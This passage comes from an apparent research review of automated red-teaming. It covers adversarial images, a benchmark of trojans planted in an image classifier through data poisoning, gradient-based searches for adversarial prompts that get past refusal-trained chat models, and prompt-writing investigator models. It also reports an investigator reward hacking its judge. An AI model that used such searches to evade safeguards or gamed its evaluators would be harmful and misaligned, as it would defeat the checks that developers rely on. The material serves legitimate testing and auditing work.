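where *a*, *b* and *s* are weights. The second term steers toward a picture of the true class, such as a burger. The third steers toward a picture that fits a prompt naming both the burger and the wrong class, such as a banana. The last term follows the classifier's gradient, averaged over altered copies of the picture so that faint speckles tend to cancel out. The tester needs white-box access to a surrogate but not to the target.

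When the surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the wrong class was similar to the true one, 99.3 percent of 2,000 pictures fooled the surrogate, and between 45.3 and 72.1 percent fooled each of eight other networks. PGD images made on the same surrogate caused error rates of only 4.4 to 11.8 percent in those eight networks, not much higher than the rates for unaltered photographs.

The transfer is impressive, but the success rate counts any picture that the network doesn't assign to the intended true class. If a burger has largely turned into a banana, every good classifier will label it a banana, which is correct but looks like excellent transfer. The automatic scores used in the main results compare the pictures' overall statistics with those of real photographs and don't establish which object a picture shows. Collins and colleagues themselves conclude that visible artifacts inflated the success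 rate in one set of tests, which used a large vision transformer as the surrogate and random wrong classes.

People can catch some of these problems. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants judge images from six attacks that can change a picture by any amount, three of which used diffusion models. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. They also found that many earlier papers had no human check. For red teaming, though, a picture that looks edited can still reveal a real failure, provided that people agree on what it shows.

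*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports a check in which a clinician read X-rays that a diffusion model had altered to mislead a classifier. The diagnosis stayed the same in 95.9 percent of cases, so most of the alterations gave little medical reason for a different classification.

### Failures in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. One common failure is to report an object that isn't there. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for whole groups of photographs that cause this. They optimized the input to a diffusion model so that the picture it produced would minimize

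−log P( "yes" ) − log( 1 − P( object detected ) )

The first probability is the vision-language model's probability of answering yes when asked, for example, whether it can see a leopard. The second is a separate object detector's probability that the picture contains one. A picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 scores about 0.16. A picture of an actual leopard might get 0.99 and 0.9, which scores 2.31. Because the search looks for low scores, it can't succeed by generating a leopard.

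As in SNAFUE, the synthetic pictures only guide a search for real ones. DASH retrieves similar photographs from a collection of billions of web images, discards any in which the detector finds the object, and keeps those for which the model still answers "yes". It then retrieves photographs similar to each of these to see whether the error recurs, and groups the results into clusters. One cluster consisted of photographs of beads that the model PaliGemma mistook for a leopard. Some beads have a leopard pattern, which may explain the association, but the ones in these photographs didn't.

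For 380 objects and three models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Optimizing the pictures requires white-box access to the tested model. A simpler version, which retrieves photographs using descriptions written by a language model, needs only the tested model's answers, but it found less than half as many images for PaliGemma (99,300 compared with 221,700).

Augustin and colleagues checked whether the failures were real, which the 2022 work did not do. They looked at ten of PaliGemma's supposed hallucinations for each object and found that 5.2 percent of the images did contain the object and 7.8 percent were ambiguous. In an older benchmark with human labels, 25.5 percent of the 137 images on which PaliGemma had supposedly hallucinated contained the object. Training PaliGemma on DASH's images raised its accuracy on a separate set of hard cases from 56.4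 to 68.0 percent but slightly lowered its performance on some other tasks.

Failures can also depend on the question asked about an image. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for difficult questions about a given set of images. As training progressed, the questions moved toward finer details and new combinations of skills. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) changed the image and the text together. This makes it harder to say what counts as a failure, because some edits change the correct answer. For example, removing one of two dogs should change the answer to "How many dogs are there?"

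VLTest runs four versions of each test: the original, one with a new image, one with new text, and one with both. It attributes a failure to the combination of new image and new text only if the model answers the first three versions correctly. All four images pass through the same image encoder and decoder, so the distortion this causes can't explain the difference. A second vision-language model judges whether the original answer still holds for each new version before seeing the tested model's response.

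The method needs only black-box access. Duan and colleagues tested three models, including the older commercial systems GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found 112 to 250 such combined failures per 1,000 tests that changed both inputs. Across their main experiments, the judge confirmed 81.7 percent of the suspected failures. People who labeled a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 88.8 to 94.6 percent of them.

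## Testing whether the tools help people find planted flaws in image classifiers

A patch that fools a network helps a developer only if someone can work out what it shows. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network so that they could check people's answers. The benchmark includes a survey that measures how well each tool's pictures help people recognize the trojans' triggers.

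### Twelve trojans in one network

The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for two epochs on ImageNet's training images, a few of which they had altered or relabeled. They picked each target class at random and chose triggers that most people would recognize.

| Type | Triggers | Training images poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
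| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 for each trojan | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The success rate is the share of validation photographs with the trigger that the network puts in the target class.

For the patch trojans, the team varied the patch's colors, added noise and blurred its edges. Otherwise the network might have learned to label any sharp-edged square "bullfrog". For the style trojans, they used software that repaints a photograph in the texture of another image. For the natural-feature trojans, such as the fork that triggers the label "cicada", they only had to relabel photographs in which a detector had found the trigger.

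Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, and the other half are class-universal, meaning they are meant to work only on images of one class. For example, the green star makes the network classify wallets as orangutans, but it isn't meant to affect anything else. To limit its effect to wallets, the team also added the star to an equal number of other photographs and kept their original labels. Planting all the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points, which is probably more than a careful attacker would accept.

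### The survey

Casper, Li and colleagues tested nine synthesis tools: TABOR, plain adversarial patches, SNAFUE, two versions of feature-level adversaries (one that perturbs an image generator's activations and one that fine-tunes the generator), and four kinds of feature visualization. The four kinds used either the Fourier or the CPPN parameterization and maximized either the target class's logit or ten units in the penultimate layer that contributed strongly to it.

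Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective. The team supplied the target class and, for tools that work with source photographs, the source class, so the tools didn't have to identify which class a trojan affected.

The team then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined images from all of them. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody took more than one. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the images resembled. The options for the fork trojan were a car, a fork, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet and a stapler. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

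### What people recognized

The table shows the share of correct answers. The averages by type follow from the scores that the team published for each trojan.

| Tool | All 12 trojans | Patch | Style | Natural feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries, perturbed generator | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| Feature-level adversaries, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
| SNAFUE | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
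| CPPN visualization, target class | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
| Plain adversarial patches | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| CPPN visualization, inner units | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| TABOR | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Fourier visualization, target class | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Fourier visualization, inner units | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| All nine combined | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |

No tool reached 50 percent. Combining all nine gave the highest score, but its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. Casper, Li and colleagues still recommend using several tools together, because each tool succeeds and fails on different trojans in ways that are hard to predict. The scores support this, but for the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, the combined survey averaged about 70 percent, while the best tool for each trigger averaged 89 percent. However, an auditor cannot know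 in advance which tool will be best.

The two visualizations of the target class show how much the search space matters. Both maximized the same logit in the same network, but 97 percent of people recognized the smiley emoji from the CPPN images and only 12 percent from the Fourier images.

TABOR scored low in this test, where its pictures looked essentially like noise. It had flagged the right class in all 20 of its developers' own ImageNet networks, but a tool can flag a class without producing a recognizable picture. Casper, Li and colleagues reproduced TABOR's original results on small triggers before adapting it to their larger ones.

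Visualizing inner units worked no better than visualizing the target class, and with CPPNs it worked worse. The team's explanation is that a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, while each unit also responds to irrelevant things. Software problems may account for some of the gap, because the standard code sometimes returned gray images for inner units.

The tools built on an image generator did much better on natural objects than on patches, although the natural triggers worked less than half as often as the patches. One likely reason is that a generator trained on photographs can produce something like a sandwich more easily than an emoji. The answer options also differed, with words for natural features and pictures for patches.

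The three highest-scoring tools all came from Casper and his collaborators, who presumably knew best how to tune them. This makes an independent test more valuable, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Why the style scores are misleading

On the style triggers, the nine tools averaged 14 percent, barely above chance. Some individual scores were higher, such as the 45 percent of people who chose jellybeans after seeing TABOR's images. But Casper, Li and colleagues doubt that such results mean much, because people don't guess at random when the images are useless. If noise happens to have the colors of one of the eight options, many people will pick that option.

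The low scores support this suspicion. Of the 36 style scores for single tools, 14 were 4 percent or lower. If 100 people guessed at random, a score that low would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so people must often have agreed on a wrong answer. They could have agreed on the right answer for equally poor reasons.

Most of the tools also had the wrong search space for this task. A style trigger changes the whole image, whereas adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE search for something to paste into part of it. The team loosened TABOR's limits so that it could change every pixel, but this didn't help.

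### People against CLIP

Surveys are expensive, so the team also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6 to 21 percent across the nine tools. That is far worse than people did with the better tools, although confidence in an option isn't directly comparable to the share of people who choose it. On this evidence, a developer could not have used CLIP to rank the tools, but newer models might do better.

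### Saliency maps and an edge detector

Saliency methods need an existing image to highlight, so Casper, Li and colleagues tested them on images that already contained a trigger. They ran 16 methods on 100 photographs with patch triggers, using a ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19, and measured how closely each saliency map matched the patch's true position.

For comparison, the researchers used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. The only method that consistently beat it was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. Five others did modestly better on average, and the remaining ten did not. The researchers warn that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features, so a compact square patch may suit it unusually well.

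The measure would also give a low score to a map that highlighted only the emoji's mouth, even if the mouth were all the network used, because it compares the map with the full square. Casper, Li and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less". Synthesis tools don't need images of the trigger, but the two groups of tools were tested differently, so their scores can't show how much better one group is than the other.

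### The 2024 competition

The team turned the benchmark into a competition for the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, it ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and offered $4,000 for the best new method that beat 49 percent, the score of the nine tools combined. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organizers showed them to 100 people. The competition also offered a separate $1,000 prize for identifying, by any means, each of four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network.

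Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four featured methods.

**RFLA-Gen2** came first in the survey and set a new record. It extends the fine-tuned generator from the 2023 benchmark with a comparison to a clean network. If a trojan makes the network label anything with a spoon as a lawn mower, the network may also start to confuse lawn mowers with ladles and spatulas, which look like spoons. A clean network wouldn't do this, so the new confusions are a clue to the trigger. RFLA-Gen2 uses them, along with success rates, to choose among the generator's patches. A separate team developed it, so its win gives some independent support to the generator approach.

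**FEUD** came second. It optimizes a rough patch, with a penalty for resembling the target class, and has a captioning model describe the result. A diffusion model then redraws the patch to fit the caption. The organizers found its images the most realistic, but if the caption is wrong, the diffusion model can produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Moore and Shriver, who developed FEUD with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, published its captions. They were right for the clownfish, star, fork and donuts, but described the sandwich as a hamburger. All four style captions were wrong. The one for the jaguar style described a dog on grass. That trojan's target class is a breed of dog, so the search had apparently returned to the target class despite the penalty.

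**TextCAVs** came third and produces words instead of pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain the method in detail. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space. The method runs many photographs through CLIP and the network under test, then fits a linear map, *h*, that predicts the network's penultimate activations from CLIP's numbers. Applied to a word, *h* estimates the activations that the word's meaning would cause. The network's sensitivity to concept *c* for class *k* is then

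*S*(*c*, *k*) = *w*ₖ · *h*(CLIP(*c*))

where *w*ₖ holds the weights that lead from the penultimate layer to the logit for *k*. Once *h* is ready, testing a new word takes one multiplication and no images.

The words that score highest usually belong to the class anyway, so the automated version looks for triggers by subtracting a clean network's scores. Suppose that for "cicada" the word "insect" scores 3.0 in the suspect network and 2.9 in the clean one, while "fork" scores 1.2 and 0.1. "Insect" scores higher in the suspect network, but its difference is only 0.1, compared with 1.1 for "fork". A language model produced the initial list of words, so this version can't find a trigger that isn't on the list. In his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) calls the survey results "mixed" and the explanations "quite noisy".

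**Prototype Generation** came fourth. It is a form of feature visualization that adjusts pixels directly and places few restrictions on the image. It searches for a varied set of images to capture more of what the network associates with a class. Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed it, found that when they maximized the logit, the class's ordinary features obscured the trojans. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but this didn't entirely solve the problem.

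The ranking fits the organizers' prediction in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that strongly restricted images would do well. Tagade and Rumbelow deliberately accepted the disadvantage of restricting their images less, arguing that strong restrictions can produce images that look sensible but misrepresent what the network learned. Tools score well in the survey when people recognize their images, so avoiding that problem does little on its own to raise a tool's score.

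### Four secret triggers

Five entries guessed the secret triggers. The fifth, by Nguyen, used SNAFUE.

| Trigger and target class | Success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
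| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. This is stronger evidence than the survey scores, because the entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. Recognizing a fork in a list with cars and ovens is much easier than coming up with "fork" unprompted. But the entrants were experts in their own tools and could use any other clue they found.

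Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses seem to describe the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with punching bags.

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs were the only entries to find all four triggers, and both methods can use a clean network. The other three entries got 7 of 12 guesses right. These results don't prove that using a clean network helped, because there were so few guesses and the methods differ in many other ways. TextCAVs can also work without a clean network if a person crosses out the expected words by hand, and the competition report doesn't specify which version produced its correct guesses.

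### From planted flaws to ordinary ones

A clean network was easy to get in the competition, since anyone can download a standard ImageNet classifier. An auditor examining a company's network may have nothing to compare it with. The comparison is also much less useful for flaws that nobody planted. If two networks are trained on the same photographs of cows on grass, both will probably rely on the grass to recognize cows, and subtracting one network's scores from the other's will hide the problem.

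Clean training data can be hard to get. Mirzaei (2025) points out in *DISTIL* that earlier methods of reconstructing triggers all assume it is available, and proposes a method that works without it.

The tools in the benchmark were also given the target class. Without it, an auditor who wanted ten images for every ImageNet class would have 10,000 to look through, and a search for class-universal triggers would have to cover 999,000 pairs of classes. Most of those images would show nothing wrong, and the survey didn't test whether people can recognize this. Every scored question involved a trojan, and participants couldn't answer "none of these", so the scores don't measure how often a tool would lead people to report a trigger that doesn't exist.

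Casper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than ordinary bugs. Even the weakest secret trigger worked 17.6 percent of the time, whereas the classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested mistook a fly on a flower for a bee in only 0.72 percent of generated pictures.

Within the benchmark, though, stronger triggers were not easier to find. The style triggers worked at least 82 percent of the time, but nobody reliably recognized them. The natural features were much weaker, yet they were the easiest for the generator-based tools. Four of the five competition entries identified the chair, the weakest of the secret triggers. The kind of trigger seems to have mattered more than its strength, at least in this range. The results can't show what would happen with an association as weak as the one between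 the fly and the flower.

Twelve trojans are also too few to rank the tools with confidence. People recognized the trojans 47 percent of the time with the perturbed generator and 42 percent with the fine-tuned one. But they recognized the fork trojan 98 percent of the time with the perturbed generator and 1 percent with the fine-tuned one. Without that trojan, the fine-tuned generator would lead by 45 to 43 percent. Surveying more people would not fix this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of trojans.

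Casper, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that many real bugs may not resemble trojans and call the benchmark "a basic sanity check". If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, a tool that misses them is unlikely to do better in practice, but finding them doesn't guarantee that it will find real flaws. Casper, Li and colleagues are cautious even about poor scores because the survey's design may have affected the results.

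In a 2023 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper gave a more positive reason for such tests. He argued that benchmarks and practical applications give researchers a signal of progress, though a muddled one, while exploratory work on what networks are doing often gives none. He also compared trojans to other dangerous behavior that appears only on unusual inputs.

Few published studies appear to have used the benchmark since the competition. Nicolson and colleagues instead tested TextCAVs on a flaw closer to an ordinary dataset bias, with no false labels or added triggers. From a collection of chest X-rays, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on the remaining data could therefore learn to use the device to identify a collapsed lung.

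They then ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by how sensitive the network's "collapsed lung" output was to each one. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a second network trained on the full data. The top five all mentioned devices, so a user could have suspected the bias without the second network for comparison. But the second network's 13 sentences show that some mentions of devices are normal, or at least that the method is noisy. The bias was also as strong as it could be, because the training data contained no exceptions.

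## Searching for prompts that make language models fail

Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so a search can't change them in small steps along a gradient, as it can with an image. A tester with white-box access can still compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model's first layer turns tokens into. Search tools for text either use this gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to swap, or skip it and train another language model to write the prompts.

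### Ranking token swaps

Swapping a token replaces its embedding, *e*, with another one, *e*′. If the loss *L* falls as the model gets closer to the failure, the gradient predicts that the swap will change the loss by about

(*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current token's embedding is (1, 2), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.2). A candidate token at (0, 3) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), so the predicted change in loss is (−1)(0.5) + (1)(−0.2) = −0.7. For a candidate at (3, 2), the predicted change is +1.0, so the search ranks the first candidate higher.

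With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible single-token swap would take 640,000 runs of the model to improve one token. A single backward calculation provides the gradient at all 20 positions, and the tool then needs only multiplication to predict how each swap would affect the loss and rank the swaps. These predictions are often wrong because they assume that the loss changes in a straight line, and a swap is too large a change for that to hold reliably. The tool therefore runs the model only on a shortlist of the most promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process. A shortlist of 500 takes less than a thousandth of the runs needed to test every swap.

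Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this approach to find short sequences of tokens that cause the same error when placed in front of any input. They call these sequences triggers, although nobody planted them. As with an adversarial patch, the search averages the loss over many inputs. In one test, a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For pairs where the second sentence did follow, putting a single common negation word in front of it made the model label 99.43 percent of them as contradictions.

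That word is useful to a developer because the team links such words to known biases in the dataset, presumably because the people who wrote its contradictory sentences often used negation. Other results were less helpful. Three unrelated words lowered a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent but offered no clue to the cause. The team had banned words that express an opinion, since the search could otherwise lower accuracy by adding a word that makes the review negative.

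ARCA, the search algorithm that Jones and colleagues built for auditing, changes tokens in the output as well as the prompt. The usual gradient-based ranking is incomplete for output tokens, because the gradient reflects only how a token affects the text after it, not how likely the model is to write that token. For the last token, the gradient is zero. One ordinary run of the model gives the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary, so ARCA adds this to the gradient's estimate. ARCA also averages gradients taken at several random tokens, which makes the estimate less dependent on the current token.

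The team tried to make the 2019 model GPT-2 write specific three-token toxic comments. For comments that at least one search produced, ARCA succeeded 58 percent of the time and AutoPrompt, an older method that uses a single gradient, succeeded 29 percent of the time. When the toxic output was not fixed in advance, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none. The team also used ARCA to search for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of US senators. Some of these revealed factual errors, such as assigning a senator to the wrong state.

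Greedy coordinate search, also from 2023, shortlists swaps at all positions in the same step, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and shortlists replacements only for that position. With the same number of runs, greedy coordinate search succeeded much more often, including against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of its prompts also worked on models that were not used in the search.

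### Why the prompts are often gibberish

The basic objective in these searches scores only the model's output, so it doesn't favor prompts that make sense, and nearly all sequences of 20 tokens are gibberish. Changing one token at a time also makes it hard to get from one sensible sentence to another, because the steps in between usually aren't sensible.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, suggest that the nonsense prompts found by search may work because the model represents them much as it represents ordinary text on the intended subject. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer activations for a prompt optimized to produce racist text and for several groups of sentences. After they compressed the results into fewer dimensions, the prompt lay close to racist sentences and far from the others. Prompts meant to produce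 anti-vaccine or flat-earth claims also lay near sentences that rejected those claims, and the model sometimes wrote text rejecting them. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from three topics and one small model.

Gibberish is a problem for red teaming because ordinary users won't type it and developers can't learn much from it, as with the speckle on an image. Jones and colleagues therefore add a fluency term to the objective, the average log-probability that the model gives each token in the prompt:

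φ(*x*) = (1 / (*m* − 1)) · Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *m* is the number of tokens and the sum starts at the second one. If the next three tokens of a prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is −1.7. If each has a probability of 0.00001, the average is −11.5. With a weight of 0.5, the second prompt loses 4.9 points more than the first, so it has to be much better at causing the failure. The team also fixed the first few words of some prompts. Even so, many of the results read like fragments rather than something a person would write.

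### Language models that write the tests

A language model produces fluent text by default, so a tester can use one to write the prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for the chatbot under test and a classifier to judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The method needs only black-box access to the chatbot.

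The simplest version gave the question-writing model a one-line instruction and sampled half a million questions. The classifier rated 18,444 of the replies (3.7 percent) as offensive. The team then tried to raise that share by giving the model examples of questions that had drawn offensive replies, by fine-tuning it on such questions, and by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for replies the classifier scored as more offensive. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its original version.

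With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the questions led to a reply that the classifier rated as offensive, a tenfold increase in failures. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model writing the questions had converged on one theme that worked. A developer reading them would mostly learn about one weakness.

With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and varied as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. The human-written questions were more often offensive themselves, at 36 percent compared with at most 19 percent for those from the trained models. The two approaches probably find different failures, so it makes sense to use both.

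### Rewarding variety

This narrowing has persisted with newer models. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a prompt writer, rewarded only for success, against a defender that learned from the writer's successes. After 24 updates, the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same harmful request was 61 to 63 percent of the untrained writer's across three runs. Meanwhile, the writer's first-attempt success rate against the original defender on 26 requests rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

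In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, so a shorter experiment would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Tava had no comparison run with a reward for diversity, so the experiment shows that narrowing happened but not how much of it such a reward would have prevented.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a reward for prompts that differ from those the writer has already tried. This reward widened coverage more than rewarding randomness in the writer's choices did, but testers have to tune its weight. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a similar reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. It made training collapse with some settings, for no clear reason.

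*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that prompt writers can satisfy the diversity terms in their reward by rewording a few strategies. A reworded prompt may score as different enough even when it exploits the same weakness.

### Investigator models

Perez and colleagues trained models to write prompts that elicit any offensive reply. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained investigator models to write a prompt that elicits a behavior described to them. A token search starts from scratch for every new behavior, while most of the computation for an investigator happens once, during training. These investigators write a single prompt, unlike an auditing agent, which investigates over many steps.

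In the simplest case, the behavior is an exact text, *y*, that the target should write. Let *q*(*x*|*y*) be the probability that the investigator writes prompt *x* when given *y*, and let *p* stand for the target's own probabilities. Training tries to maximize

E [ log *p*(*y*|*x*) − β₁ log *q*(*x*|*y*) + β₂ log *p*(*x*) ]

averaged over target texts and over the prompts the investigator writes for them. The first term is the elicitation reward, which is high when the prompt makes the target likely to write *y*. The second rewards diversity, because −log *q*(*x*|*y*) is large on average only if the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third rewards fluency, since the target gives gibberish a very low probability.

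If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to *p*(*y*|*x*)·*p*(*x*), which by Bayes' rule is how likely that prompt is to have come before *y*. Suppose one prompt leads to *y* half the time, and another does so a tenth of the time but is ten times as common. The products are in the ratio 0.5 to 1, so the investigator should write the second prompt twice as often. The team generally used smaller weights, which put more emphasis on prompts that work reliably.

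Getting a model's response to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. The researchers therefore collected prompts, recorded the target's responses, and fine-tuned the investigator on the reversed pairs, so that it learned to predict the prompt from the response. One version used about 110,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The target in most experiments was Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and the investigator started from the same model.

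An investigator trained this way writes prompts on the right subject, but they often don't produce the desired text. The next stage is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The investigator writes several prompts for the same *y*, and the software ranks them by *p*(*y*|*x*). For a better prompt *x*₊ and a worse one *x*₋, training maximizes

log σ( β · [ log( *q*(*x*₊|*y*) / *q*₀(*x*₊|*y*) ) − log( *q*(*x*₋|*y*) / *q*₀(*x*₋|*y*) ) ] )

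where *q*₀ is the investigator before the update, β is a weight, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression rises as the investigator makes the better prompt more likely, and the worse one less likely, than before. This stage needs the target's probabilities for a given text but not its gradients.

Preference optimization often led the investigator to prompt the target to repeat the text. That works, but it shows little except that the target can follow instructions.

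### Penalizing strategies already found

The last stage trains a series of investigators, each of which avoids what the earlier ones did. It is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. In each round, preference optimization uses the reward

log *p*(*y*|*x*) − λ log *q̄*(*x*|*y*)

where *q̄* is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ is a weight. Suppose a request to repeat the text has an elicitation score of −0.5, and the earlier investigators give it a log-probability of −5. Another prompt has a score of −1, and they give it −40. With λ at 0.1, the rewards are −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and −1 + 4 = 3, so the new prompt wins despite working less well. The penalty covers everything the earlier investigators were likely to write, including rewordings they would have produced themselves.

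The team first tested the method on 4,096 passages that the target model had generated as continuations of web pages, so they knew a suitable prompt existed for each. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Investigator | Average elicitation score | Best score among several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| With preference optimization | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
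| Four Frank-Wolfe rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Preference optimization improved the average prompt but cut the entropy by more than half. The combined investigators' average prompt was worse than the preference-optimized one, but their best prompts were better and their entropy was more than three times as high. This trade-off suits red teaming because a tester can try many prompts and keep the ones that work. First-round prompts mostly repeated the passage, while prompts from later rounds put a table of facts in front of it or used text that led naturally into it.

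### Hallucinations and aberrant behaviors

A tester usually cares about a kind of behavior rather than an exact text. Li and colleagues describe the behavior with a rubric, which consists of a question about the response and the answer they want. Another language model, the verifier, scores how well a response fits the rubric. One investigator writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and a second finds a prompt that leads the target to that response. Training one model to go straight from rubric to prompt did no better than training on reversed pairs alone.

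The team took 3,600 rubrics for hallucinations from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. They took another 3,804, for aberrant behaviors, from symptom descriptions in a manual of mental disorders. The table shows the share of rubrics for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded, according to a language-model judge.

| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviors |
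|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With preference optimization | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Frank-Wolfe rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The 85 percent figure is how often at least one of 25 prompts succeeds, not how often the target hallucinates. If each prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7 percent would be enough to produce that figure. Using 25 prompts from each of the three rounds raised it to 93 percent.

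Most of the success also came from the first stage. The later stages added 3.5 percentage points for hallucinations and 5.2 for aberrant behaviors. Both baselines are earlier versions of the same investigator, so the table doesn't show how often plain questions about the same misconceptions would have worked. Preference optimization helped far more when the target had to write exact harmful sentences. It raised the success rate on 574 such sentences from 2.6 to 98.8 percent. Most of the published examples for this task are instructions to repeat the sentence.

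Some of the published successes are debatable. For a rubric about the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator's prompt was a first-person horror story about having been bitten, and the target continued in the same style. That satisfies the rubric, but a person would probably call it fiction rather than a false claim. For the aberrant behaviors, several prompts asked the target to rewrite a text from the point of view of someone who couldn't throw things away. The response showed the symptom because the prompt had requested a character who had it. An example about bullfighting is more convincing, since the prompt asked an ordinary question and the target wrongly suggested that a cape's color provokes the bull.

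### The judge as part of the search

Li and colleagues report some reward hacking, in which the investigator learns to produce prompts that satisfy the judge without eliciting the intended behavior. The weakness lies in the rubric and the judge, since the investigator did what its objective rewarded. Jones and colleagues had the same problem with a neural toxicity classifier. Their search found text that the classifier rated as toxic but wasn't, so they replaced the classifier with a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

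The choice of judge can change a result even when nothing is optimizing against the judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) applied two judges to the same prompts and responses from Garak, a widely used open-source testing tool. One was Garak's built-in judge, which mostly uses simple rules such as keyword matching, and the other was a language model. The judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of 25 test categories, and on more than half in six.

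The judges were compared with a third model, which had agreed with a human annotator on 93 percent of 200 responses. Across the 22 categories, the built-in judges agreed with this reference model 72 percent of the time, and the language model agreed with it 89 percent of the time. In one category, the built-in judges agreed with it only 2 percent of the time, but they did better than the language model in four categories. A majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

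Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It gives the share of flagged responses that are real failures as

π*η* / ( π*η* + (1 − π)*φ* )

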